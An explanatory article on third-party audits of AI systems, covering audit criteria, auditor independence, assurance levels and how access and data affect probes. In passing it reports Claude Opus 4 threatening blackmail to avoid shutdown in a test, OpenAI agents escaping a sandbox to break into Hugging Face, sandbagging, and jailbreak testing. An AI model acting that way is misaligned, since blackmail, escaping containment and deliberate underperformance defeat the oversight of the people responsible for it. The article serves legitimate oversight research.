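# Third-party AI audits: what they can verify, and how their timing limits what they can change

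## What is a third-party audit of an AI system?

In a third-party audit of an AI system, someone independent of both the developer and the customer systematically compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The auditor may examine a single model (the trained program at the core of the system), a product that a company has built around it, or the company itself. Other industries have long used independent checks like this. Modern financial auditing took shape in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were financing American railways, and independent laboratories have for decades tested toys and electronics for hazards before they go on sale.

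Third-party auditing is new in AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that at the end of 2025 no audits of the most capable ("frontier") systems met their demanding definition, though a field of partial assessments was growing. Several of the paper's more than forty co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so its case for more auditing comes partly from interested parties. Its definitions are useful even to readers who don't accept that case.

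### Subject, criteria, evidence, conclusion

The *Audit* entry in a European Union Agency for Railways glossary defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far the subject fulfils the audit criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the same definition in one of its standards.

An audit has four parts. The *subject* is whatever the auditor examines. The *criteria* are the rules, standards, thresholds or company promises against which the auditor compares what they find. ERA's *Audit evidence* entry defines *evidence* as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The *conclusion* is the auditor's reported judgement of how far the subject meets the criteria. It can be more detailed than a yes or no, such as when a company meets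 nine requirements and fails the tenth.

In a financial audit, a company's annual accounts might show ten million pounds in the bank and four million owed by customers. The accounts are the subject of the audit, and the accounting standards the company must follow are the criteria. For evidence, the auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance directly and traces each invoice in a sample of unpaid ones to a delivery note. The auditor then signs an opinion that the accounts give a fair picture, that they do so except for certain items, or that they do not. The opinion does not cover whether the company's products are worth buying. It also does not guarantee that there was no fraud, although the public often thinks it does, a misunderstanding that accountants call the "expectations gap". How much confidence a conclusion deserves (its assurance level) depends on the auditor's access, time and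 methods.

An AI case has the same parts, though the criteria tend to be softer. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them is Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who run them. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. The subject is a selection of OpenAI's models, some of them unreleased, together with the training and monitoring around them. For criteria, Apollo has four claims to check:

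- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- the models have not attempted it while in use inside the company;
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The evidence for the first stage includes saved versions of the models from different points in training, training data, test results, records of interventions, behaviours that monitoring systems flagged, and conversations with researchers. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months as *embedded assessors*. They will publish two reports containing their conclusions and the questions they could not assess.

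Those criteria are loose by the standards of accounting. They don't define how demanding a test must be to count as strong, or how visible a line of reasoning must be to count as detectable, so much depends on the assessors' own judgement. The problem extends well beyond OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators often leave the standard for passing or failing a model implicit. Criteria were already in dispute when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) records that commenters disagreed on whether independent audits were possible without agreed criteria. The agency concluded that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls that govern it.

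ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutes, published standards and the audited organisation's own policies among the criteria an audit can use. An audit against a company's own policy still counts as an audit, but a company that promises little can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply laws and industry best practice as well.

### First, second and third parties

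In a *first-party* audit, an organisation examines itself. In a *second-party* audit, it examines a supplier or another outside body in which it has an interest, as a bank might test a vendor's chatbot before buying it. In a *third-party* audit, the examiner is independent of both sides. ISO includes certification, accreditation and statutory audits in this category.

Under the definition in ERA's glossary, an internal audit remains internal even when an external firm conducts it on the organisation's behalf. Some current arrangements are harder to classify. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will analyse models during training to help with debugging and will publish what it discovers. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for the work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it at least partly first-party. The tests that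 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have run on each other's systems raise a different problem, since a competitor is an outsider but hardly disinterested.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, suggests looking at how much the developer controls which systems the inquiry covers, what questions the assessors may ask, and how much of the findings they may disclose. OpenAI's agreements leave it considerable control over these matters. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to.

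Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is hard to meet in full while evaluators need the company's agreement for contracts and access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A notorious precedent in financial auditing is Arthur Andersen, which earned roughly as much from advising the energy company Enron ($27 million) as from auditing it ($25 million), and was in a position to audit work it had helped to design.

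### Evaluation, verification and red-teaming

People often use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably, as Bogen complains. Brundage and colleagues define *evaluation* as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. They define *verification* as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a published figure for the computing power used in training. Their general term, *assessment*, covers work that involves either or both.

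They define an *audit* as an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For a frontier developer, they expect an audit to include both verification and evaluation, and to rest on deep, secure access to non-public information. Most of the outside testing they found did not meet that last condition, because most evaluators saw only what an ordinary user sees.

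Bogen describes *red-teaming* as a method of adversarial testing that tries to draw problematic outputs or vulnerabilities out of a system, and notes that its aims can be quite different. A team looking for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of people using the system freely and realistically, while a team checking whether a safeguard holds needs specialists in the behaviour it should block.

A 2024 test illustrates the differences between evaluation, red-teaming, verification and audit. The US and British governments' AI institutes jointly examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* summarises the results. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones, and measuring this performance is evaluation. The institutes also red-teamed the model by trying jailbreaks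 (prompts that get a model to do what its developer meant to prevent), and obtained answers that the safeguards should have stopped. If Anthropic had claimed in advance that the model would fail most apprentice-level tasks, checking that claim would have been verification. An audit would have required a criterion, such as a threshold in the developer's *safety framework* (its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do about them), and a reported conclusion on whether the company had kept to it.

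### Who the auditors are

The specialists are few. Brundage and colleagues put the whole dedicated workforce for frontier safety evaluation at probably a few hundred full-time staff. They fall into several groups:

- *Non-profit evaluators* test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are the best known, and SecureBio does similar work on biological risks.
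- *Government institutes*, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models from companies that agree to take part, sometimes before release.
- *Accounting, consulting and certification firms* have long audited companies' information security against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and some are moving into AI: Anthropic is working with Accenture as an evaluator.
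- *Notified bodies* are accredited organisations that carry out conformity assessment in the European Union, which means that they check whether a product meets specified requirements. For high-risk products they must review the design, run tests and report before the manufacturer can sell.

Lawmakers have begun to regulate third-party AI auditors. In September 2026, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators.

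### The decisions in a system's life

An audit takes place after some decisions about an AI system have been made and before others. The main decisions, in order, are these.

1. **Purpose.** The developer decides what to build and for whom, whether a general-purpose assistant or a tool that sorts job applications.
2. **Data and design.** It chooses what the model will learn from, how to structure it and which safeguards to build in.
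3. **Training.** It commits computing power to a training run, saves versions of the model along the way (checkpoints), and decides whether to continue, adjust or stop.
4. **Internal deployment.** It puts the model to use inside the company, often before any release. Staff may give it wider permissions than the public product will have, and some models never leave this stage.
5. **Release.** It offers the model to selected partners or the public, or publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work.
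6. **Later changes.** It connects new tools, rewrites standing instructions, loosens a filter or trains the model further. Such changes can alter what a system does, or what people can misuse it for, even if the underlying model stays the same.
7. **Withdrawal.** It stops offering the system. A company can switch off a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

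Real development is less orderly than the list, because a large developer has many models at different stages at once and uses older ones while it trains the next.

An audit can take place before or after any of these decisions. Reviewers could read a training plan before the run begins, test a checkpoint halfway through, review logs of internal use, or return after release to check whether the product still matches the one they tested. In practice, audits have tended to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, they usually took place at the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then the developer has made the first three decisions and often the fourth. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, when a model might, for instance, corrupt the training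 of its successor. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But Brundage and colleagues describe similar timing, finding that outside testers rarely got a model more than a few weeks before launch.

### Two meanings of "access"

*Auditor access* is what the auditor may see and use. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see part of how the system works, such as the model's written reasoning. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the weights and the activations (the model's internal signals as it runs). A developer can separately grant or refuse access to documents, logs, training data and interviews with staff.

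An *access decision* is the developer's choice of who may use the system: its own staff, selected partners, the public, or anyone who downloads the weights. Companies call both of these "access" and arrange both in tiers, so they are easy to confuse.

A developer can give auditors wide access to a system while restricting who may use it, or do the reverse. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes how six METR employees received company hardware, office space and a view of internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, though customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture stayed off limits. This gave the auditor generous access but did not change who may use Claude. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives the public the widest access to the model, yet it may still withhold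 the training data, internal test results and access to its staff from an auditor. Trusted partners who use a system early may learn a good deal about it, but their use is not an audit unless they compare what they find with stated criteria and report a conclusion.

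## Which claims can an audit settle?

Suppose an AI developer publishes this sentence: "We tested the model for dangerous cyber capability, and our safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level." An auditor can't give a single verdict on it, because it combines several claims that need different evidence. Some are about documents, some are about the model's behaviour, and one is about how much risk other people should tolerate.

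An auditor may confirm a claim, refute it, look for a counterexample without finding one, or be unable to check it. The table splits the developer's sentence into six claims. The developer does not state the fourth and fifth outright, but anyone reassured by the sentence is relying on both.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| A report of the cyber tests exists | A record exists | Yes |
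| Staff ran the tests as the report describes, before the decision to release | A procedure was followed | Yes, for the cases the auditor examines |
| The model got the reported scores, and the safeguards blocked the reported share of attack requests | A system did X in a test | Yes, by repeating the test |
| With the safeguards on, nobody can get serious help with an attack | A system cannot do X | An auditor can refute it but not confirm it |
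| The company left out no worse result and no more dangerous version | Nothing relevant was hidden | An auditor can refute it, but can confirm it only by assuming some things |
| The risk that remains is acceptable | A judgement about risk | Not without an agreed threshold |

### Records and procedures

An auditor can check that a test report exists by asking for it. If the company can't produce it, that nearly refutes the claim. The main danger is that someone wrote or altered the report after the fact, so a careful auditor also checks the file's history and talks to the people who wrote it.

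Much of the certification now sold concerns records and procedures. According to CEPA, a policy institute, ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies, not ISO, check compliance. A customer can learn from a certificate that a company has a process for assessing cyber risk, but not what the process found.

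Checking that staff followed a procedure takes more work. The auditor compares the dates of the tests with the date of the release decision, asks staff which people could have delayed the launch, and repeats a sample of the tests to see whether the results match. A single breach refutes a claim that the company always follows its procedure. Finding no breach confirms the claim only for the sample, and the auditor has to assume that the rest is similar.

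### What a system did, and what it cannot do

An auditor can confirm that a model did something in a test by reading the transcript or running the test again. To check a developer's claim that safeguards reduce how often the model helps with harmful requests, the auditor also has to test the model with the safeguards off. If the system refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with an attack, and the model refuses 90 of them without the safeguards, the safeguards account for only five refusals.

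Audits have a harder time settling what a test result means for ordinary use. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers let models read a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose. The transcript is good evidence that the model did this but poor evidence of how often a model would do it at work, because the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. The UK AI Security Institute complained that year that many tests of this kind lack control conditions, such as a run of the same scenario without the pressure. An auditor who confirms a result therefore needs to report the test conditions with it.

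A single working attack refutes the claim that a system *cannot* do something, but no number of failed attempts confirms it. The testers may have used weak prompts, stopped too soon or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". More trials strengthen the evidence, but statistical limits restrict what they can show about rare failures.

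An honest auditor therefore reports how hard they looked. In a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, a three-week evaluation through an API (the interface that paying customers use) found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An auditor can support that claim, but nobody could support a press release that shortened it to "auditors found the system safe".

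### Whether anything relevant is missing

All these verdicts depend on the auditor having seen the right material. The developer might have run three sets of cyber tests and reported two, or might be using a stronger model internally. Finding the third set would refute the developer's claim to have reported everything, but not finding it proves little, because the developer largely decides where the auditor can look.

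Auditors can make concealment harder. They can compare the company's account of its training runs with records of how much computing power was used. A large unexplained block of use might point to an undisclosed model. They can also choose which logs to read and speak to staff under whistleblower protection. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying bounties to employees who report omissions, but concede that very small acts can still matter a great deal, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

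A 2026 investigation shows how much the agreed scope can leave out. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that the scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. From roughly 1,300 transcripts, the researchers reconstructed the message board the agents had used to communicate. Under these terms, they could establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had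 missed warning signs while training them.

An auditor may also know about a gap but not be free to mention it in the published audit. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is more open. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand but cannot veto publication. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, so readers could learn that something important was withheld,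 though not what it was.

Auditors also need a way to report that they could not check something, without readers mistaking this for a pass or a fail. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings. The lowest means that the auditor had inadequate access, and the next means that access was adequate but the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. If the auditor cannot rate even one part of the system for lack of access, the whole system gets the lowest rating. This stops a developer from earning a good overall rating by granting access only to the parts likely to do well. The drawback is that the overall rating can hide a proven failure in one area when access was inadequate in another, so readers also need to see the ratings for each stage of development. If a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues go further and want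 the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as some financial auditing standards allow.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

An auditor can examine how the developer estimated the remaining risk and whether the estimate follows from the evidence. If the company's safety framework or a law sets a threshold, the auditor can also judge whether the estimate falls below it. The developer in the example says only that the risk is "acceptable". To confirm that, the auditor would have to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for the model's benefits, and expertise in testing models doesn't qualify anyone to make that decision for the public.

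Legislators disagree about how much of this judgement to leave to auditors. From January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* contrasts this with a federal bill that two members of Congress released as a draft in June 2026. Under that bill, auditors would also assess whether a company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks and, if not, what it should do differently. Unless the government defined "adequate", the auditors would in effect write part of the standard they apply.

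### When a true finding misleads

Suppose an auditor sends a developer's public chatbot 500 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the chatbot refuses them all. The auditor reports this accurately, but readers conclude that the company has its cyber risk under control. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an *abstraction error*, which means treating one part of a company's activity as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

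*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The company might give security firms a less restricted version, or let its own staff use a stronger model. Even two versions from a single training run can differ a good deal. MINT Lab describes an experiment in which Apollo Research took checkpoints from one OpenAI training run, which had included no safety training, and trained them further for the test. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the automated grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one.

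*Configuration drift* happens when the system changes after the test. If the company loosens a filter or connects the chatbot to a tool that runs code, the 500 refusals no longer describe the product people are using. The Straits Times notes that the review of OpenAI's monitoring assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later said it had patched the vulnerabilities the evaluators found in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published in October.

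Brundage and colleagues use the term *non-compositional safety* to mean that parts can be safe separately but dangerous together. Suppose a chatbot refuses to plan an attack. Someone can still connect it to a program that splits the attack into small jobs, such as explaining an error message, listing the machines on a network and tidying up a script. Each request looks harmless, so the chatbot answers it. Conversely, strong controls around a dangerous model can keep the risk low.

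*Boundary mismatch* occurs when an auditor examines a well-defended way into a system while a weaker one stays open. For example, a chatbot's public interface may have good filters and usage limits, but a thief who copies the weights from a poorly protected server can run the model without them. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

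They conclude that auditors should study the whole company, as Miles Brundage also argues on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). That would catch many abstraction errors, but it makes the claim much harder to settle. An auditor can finish testing one chatbot, but no team can inspect everything a large developer does, so a conclusion about the company depends more on sampling and on the assumption that the sample misses nothing important. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this objection to METR's work at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and thinks outsiders should treat the exercise as a pilot.

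### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants have long distinguished between two levels of assurance. They give *limited assurance* after doing less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and report that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. They give *reasonable assurance* when they have gathered enough evidence to say positively that the accounts give a fair picture.

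Brundage and colleagues adapted the idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table describes each level and shows when, as of January 2026, they expected it to be ready. They call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; written reasoning; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need skilled testing to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
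| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
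| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception that involves collusion or compromised monitoring; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
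| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware and sites at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company says. At level 2, they rely on evidence they gathered themselves but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At level 3, they look for deception and assume their monitoring tools work. Level 4 is for cases where a company or government with ample resources might be trying to cheat. The authors suggest it could one day help verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

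For the developer's sentence about cyber risk, a level 1 audit can confirm that the report exists and repeat some of the tests. A level 2 audit can also establish whether staff followed the procedure in the cases examined. Only levels 3 and 4 seriously address whether the company hid anything. Testing at every level can strengthen the evidence that the model cannot help with an attack, but no audit can determine how much risk to accept.

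None of the four levels covers whether the people who build AI systems understand them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) surveys existing audit and assurance schemes and finds none that has proposed auditing this. A company could keep perfect records of a training run that no one on its staff could explain.

### What happened to the forecasts

The forecast for level 2 depended on progress in protecting companies' intellectual property during audits and in developing standard methods. In late August 2026, after the forecast window had closed, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a notable advance in protecting intellectual property, which it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API normally reveals the test questions to the developer, which could then train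 on them. The developer could instead hand over the weights, but this almost never happens.

In the double-blind test, both sides approved the code that would run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner cannot read. They then put their secrets into the enclave. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage heads, tested a small Gemini model with unreleased questions from the industry body MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own set of questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

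The method still required some trust in Google because, as MINT Lab explains, the evaluators could not inspect all of the code and Google's own services verified the enclave. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. Besides test results, a level 2 auditor needs decision records and staff interviews, which an enclave built for running tests doesn't provide.

Standard methods are further behind. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as independence and access. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, called it an early "bronze standard" and said audits still needed a more detailed "gold standard". In October 2026, Jefferson Public Radio reported that California had asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

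Access has improved faster. METR and Redwood had the deep access to OpenAI's code, documents and some technical staff that a level 2 audit needs, but each sent one researcher for three weeks, and they examined only one monitoring system. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, using staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. That study was long enough for level 2, but it covered the pace of development, not whether the company's safety practices were sound. The embedded assessments that began at Anthropic in October, and those that OpenAI agreed to in November, come closer to the full description.

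By late November 2026, no developer or auditor appeared to have announced a completed level 2 audit, although an audit could meet the requirements without being called one. The parts of such an audit now exist separately, several months later than the authors expected.

Level 3 looks unlikely by early 2027. It requires authority to examine any system or decision, but even METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes the models' architecture. It also requires someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. METR accepts no payment for its work, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its other embedded evaluator, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

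## How do auditors test a system, and how much access do they need?

Auditors can study how a company built and ran an AI system, or they can test the system itself. Most audits need both, because a document may describe a safeguard that nobody switched on, and a test may show that a safeguard fails but not whether the company knew.

### Documents, logs and interviews

In a *document review*, the auditor reads test reports, training plans, code, descriptions of the training data and records of decisions, and compares them with one another and with what the company promised. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this *outside-the-box access*, because the material concerns the system's development and use, not its inner workings. A typical finding is that a safety framework requires a cyber test before every release, but the file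 for one release contains none. Documents also help the auditor choose later tests. For instance, if the training data included many working exploits, the auditor has reason to test the model's cyber skills more closely. But reading can't reveal a problem that nobody at the company noticed or wrote down.

*Logs* record what the system did in use. The algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil explains in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024) that she works from all the historical data she can get, because it shows how a system treated actual people. If a hospital's program steered Black patients towards less care than equally ill white patients, the logs would show it. Logs are much weaker evidence about an unreleased model or a disaster that has not happened.

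In *staff interviews*, the auditor asks how the work was really done. Two engineers might separately say that a test the report describes as complete was stopped early because the launch date had arrived. The auditor would then check the logs for confirmation. Interviews miss what staff don't know, have forgotten or are afraid to say.

### Tests of the system itself

The simplest method is to *re-run the developer's own tests*. The auditor uses the same questions, scoring code and model version and checks whether the scores match. If the developer reported that the model solved 36% of a set of hacking tasks and the auditor gets 52%, the developer may have allowed the model fewer attempts. Matching scores rule out some errors and made-up results, but if a test is badly designed, re-running it will produce misleading scores again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their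 own measures as well.

*Private test sets* contain questions that the developer has never seen. A model that scores 80% on the developer's questions and 55% on new ones of equal difficulty has probably memorised some answers or been tuned to the test. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Even with a private set, auditors can miss flaws that its questions don't cover, and they can't rule out that the model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

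*Adversarial probing*, or red-teaming, gets stronger with more access. With black-box access, the auditor can rephrase requests by hand, run a program that tries thousands of variations, or develop an attack on an openly available model and try it on the target. White-box access also lets the auditor use *gradients*, which show how a small change to the input would move the model towards a forbidden answer, to guide the search for an attack. Auditors report the attacks that work, ideally with how often each one succeeds. If the attacks fail, that is better evidence that the system can resist attack when the auditor had gradients, because the attacks were stronger.

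*Testing with safeguards removed* shows what a model can do without the product's restrictions. The developer can switch off the filters around the model, or let the auditor *fine-tune* it (train it a little further) so that it stops refusing requests. Suppose a model refuses 100 questions about growing a pathogen, but answers 70 of them correctly after brief fine-tuning. The model already had the knowledge, and anyone who obtained its weights could extract it. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or guards them poorly. The result doesn't show what a customer could get from the finished product.

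*Inspection of internals* means looking at the model's activations as it works. An auditor might train a *probe*, a small program that reads the activations and predicts, say, whether the model is lying. Another tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks activations into features that people can often label, such as "criticism of government". A finding usually suggests what to investigate next. For example, if the feature for AI regulation is active on unrelated questions, the auditor might ask the model about regulation. The tools produce a lot of noise, and a probe can only detect what it learned from its training examples.

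Finally, the auditor has to *check that the audited model is the deployed one*. One way is to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the audited weights and settings with that of the version on the company's servers. Without access to those fingerprints, the auditor can send the same prompts many times to the audited version and the public service and compare the patterns of answers. A consistent difference suggests a different model, filter or set of instructions. A match is weaker evidence, because the two versions might differ only on prompts the auditor didn't send, and the company could change the product the next day. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds, with software monitoring for changes.

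### What access, queries and computing power each buy

Auditors benefit from more access, more queries and more computing power, but developers resist giving the first, and the other two cost money. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each resource contributes. They trained probes to do the auditor's job and varied three things: how much of the model was exposed to the probe (*access*), how many queries the probe could use (*data*), and how large the probe was (*compute*). They ran each combination 64 times, on three tasks.

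| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must find out | How far apart the model's average predictions are for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
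| Access, from least to most | Prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Reply text; word probabilities; hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Compute (probe parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access, up to the first hidden layer |

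A *classifier* sorts inputs into categories, such as "approve" and "reject". *Hidden layers* are the intermediate stages of a model's calculation. The researchers gave the probe access to these layers starting from the output end, so the "first" hidden layer is the one closest to the model's answer.

**The fairness gap.** For two groups, the gap is

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

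If a model approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 0.15. To get models with many different gaps, the researchers rewarded unequal treatment in some training runs and penalised it in others. They then measured how far, on average, the probe's estimate was from the true gap. Larger probes cut this error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Looking inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

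**Manipulated answers.** In this test, a dishonest developer responds to a query with the model's answer to a different one. To make the cheating hard to spot, the researchers picked a similar input on which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

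A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. Averaged over the other settings, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Probes with all of these averaged about 0.69, which is far from reliable, although the average includes probes that had just one query per model. Increasing the number of queries beyond about 100 improved scores little.

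The appendix describes a cruder form of cheating that was much easier to catch. The researchers took the nearest input with the opposite prediction. This tended to select inputs on which the model had low confidence, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost every time. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer cheats.

**Lie detection.** The third task used replies from an existing collection, Liars' Bench. Each model had classified simple statements, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", as true or false. Its standing instructions sometimes included deceiving the user. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not those instructions.

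On average, access to the first hidden layer added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers, but only about 0.06 when it did. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A simple logistic regression did about as well as the best probes in almost every case, so the size of the auditor's tool wasn't what limited the results.

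### The "exchange rate", and where it fails

Two resources are *fungible* if an auditor can use less of one and more of the other and still do equally well. Goyal and colleagues draw this as a contour map, where each line joins the combinations that produce the same audit quality. If a line runs from "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", its slope shows how many extra queries make up for a given loss of access. If the lines run parallel to one axis, more of that axis's resource doesn't improve audit quality.

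An auditor who is refused a look inside a model would like to know whether thirty times as many transcripts would make up for it. With the largest probe, the appendix gives these average scores:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

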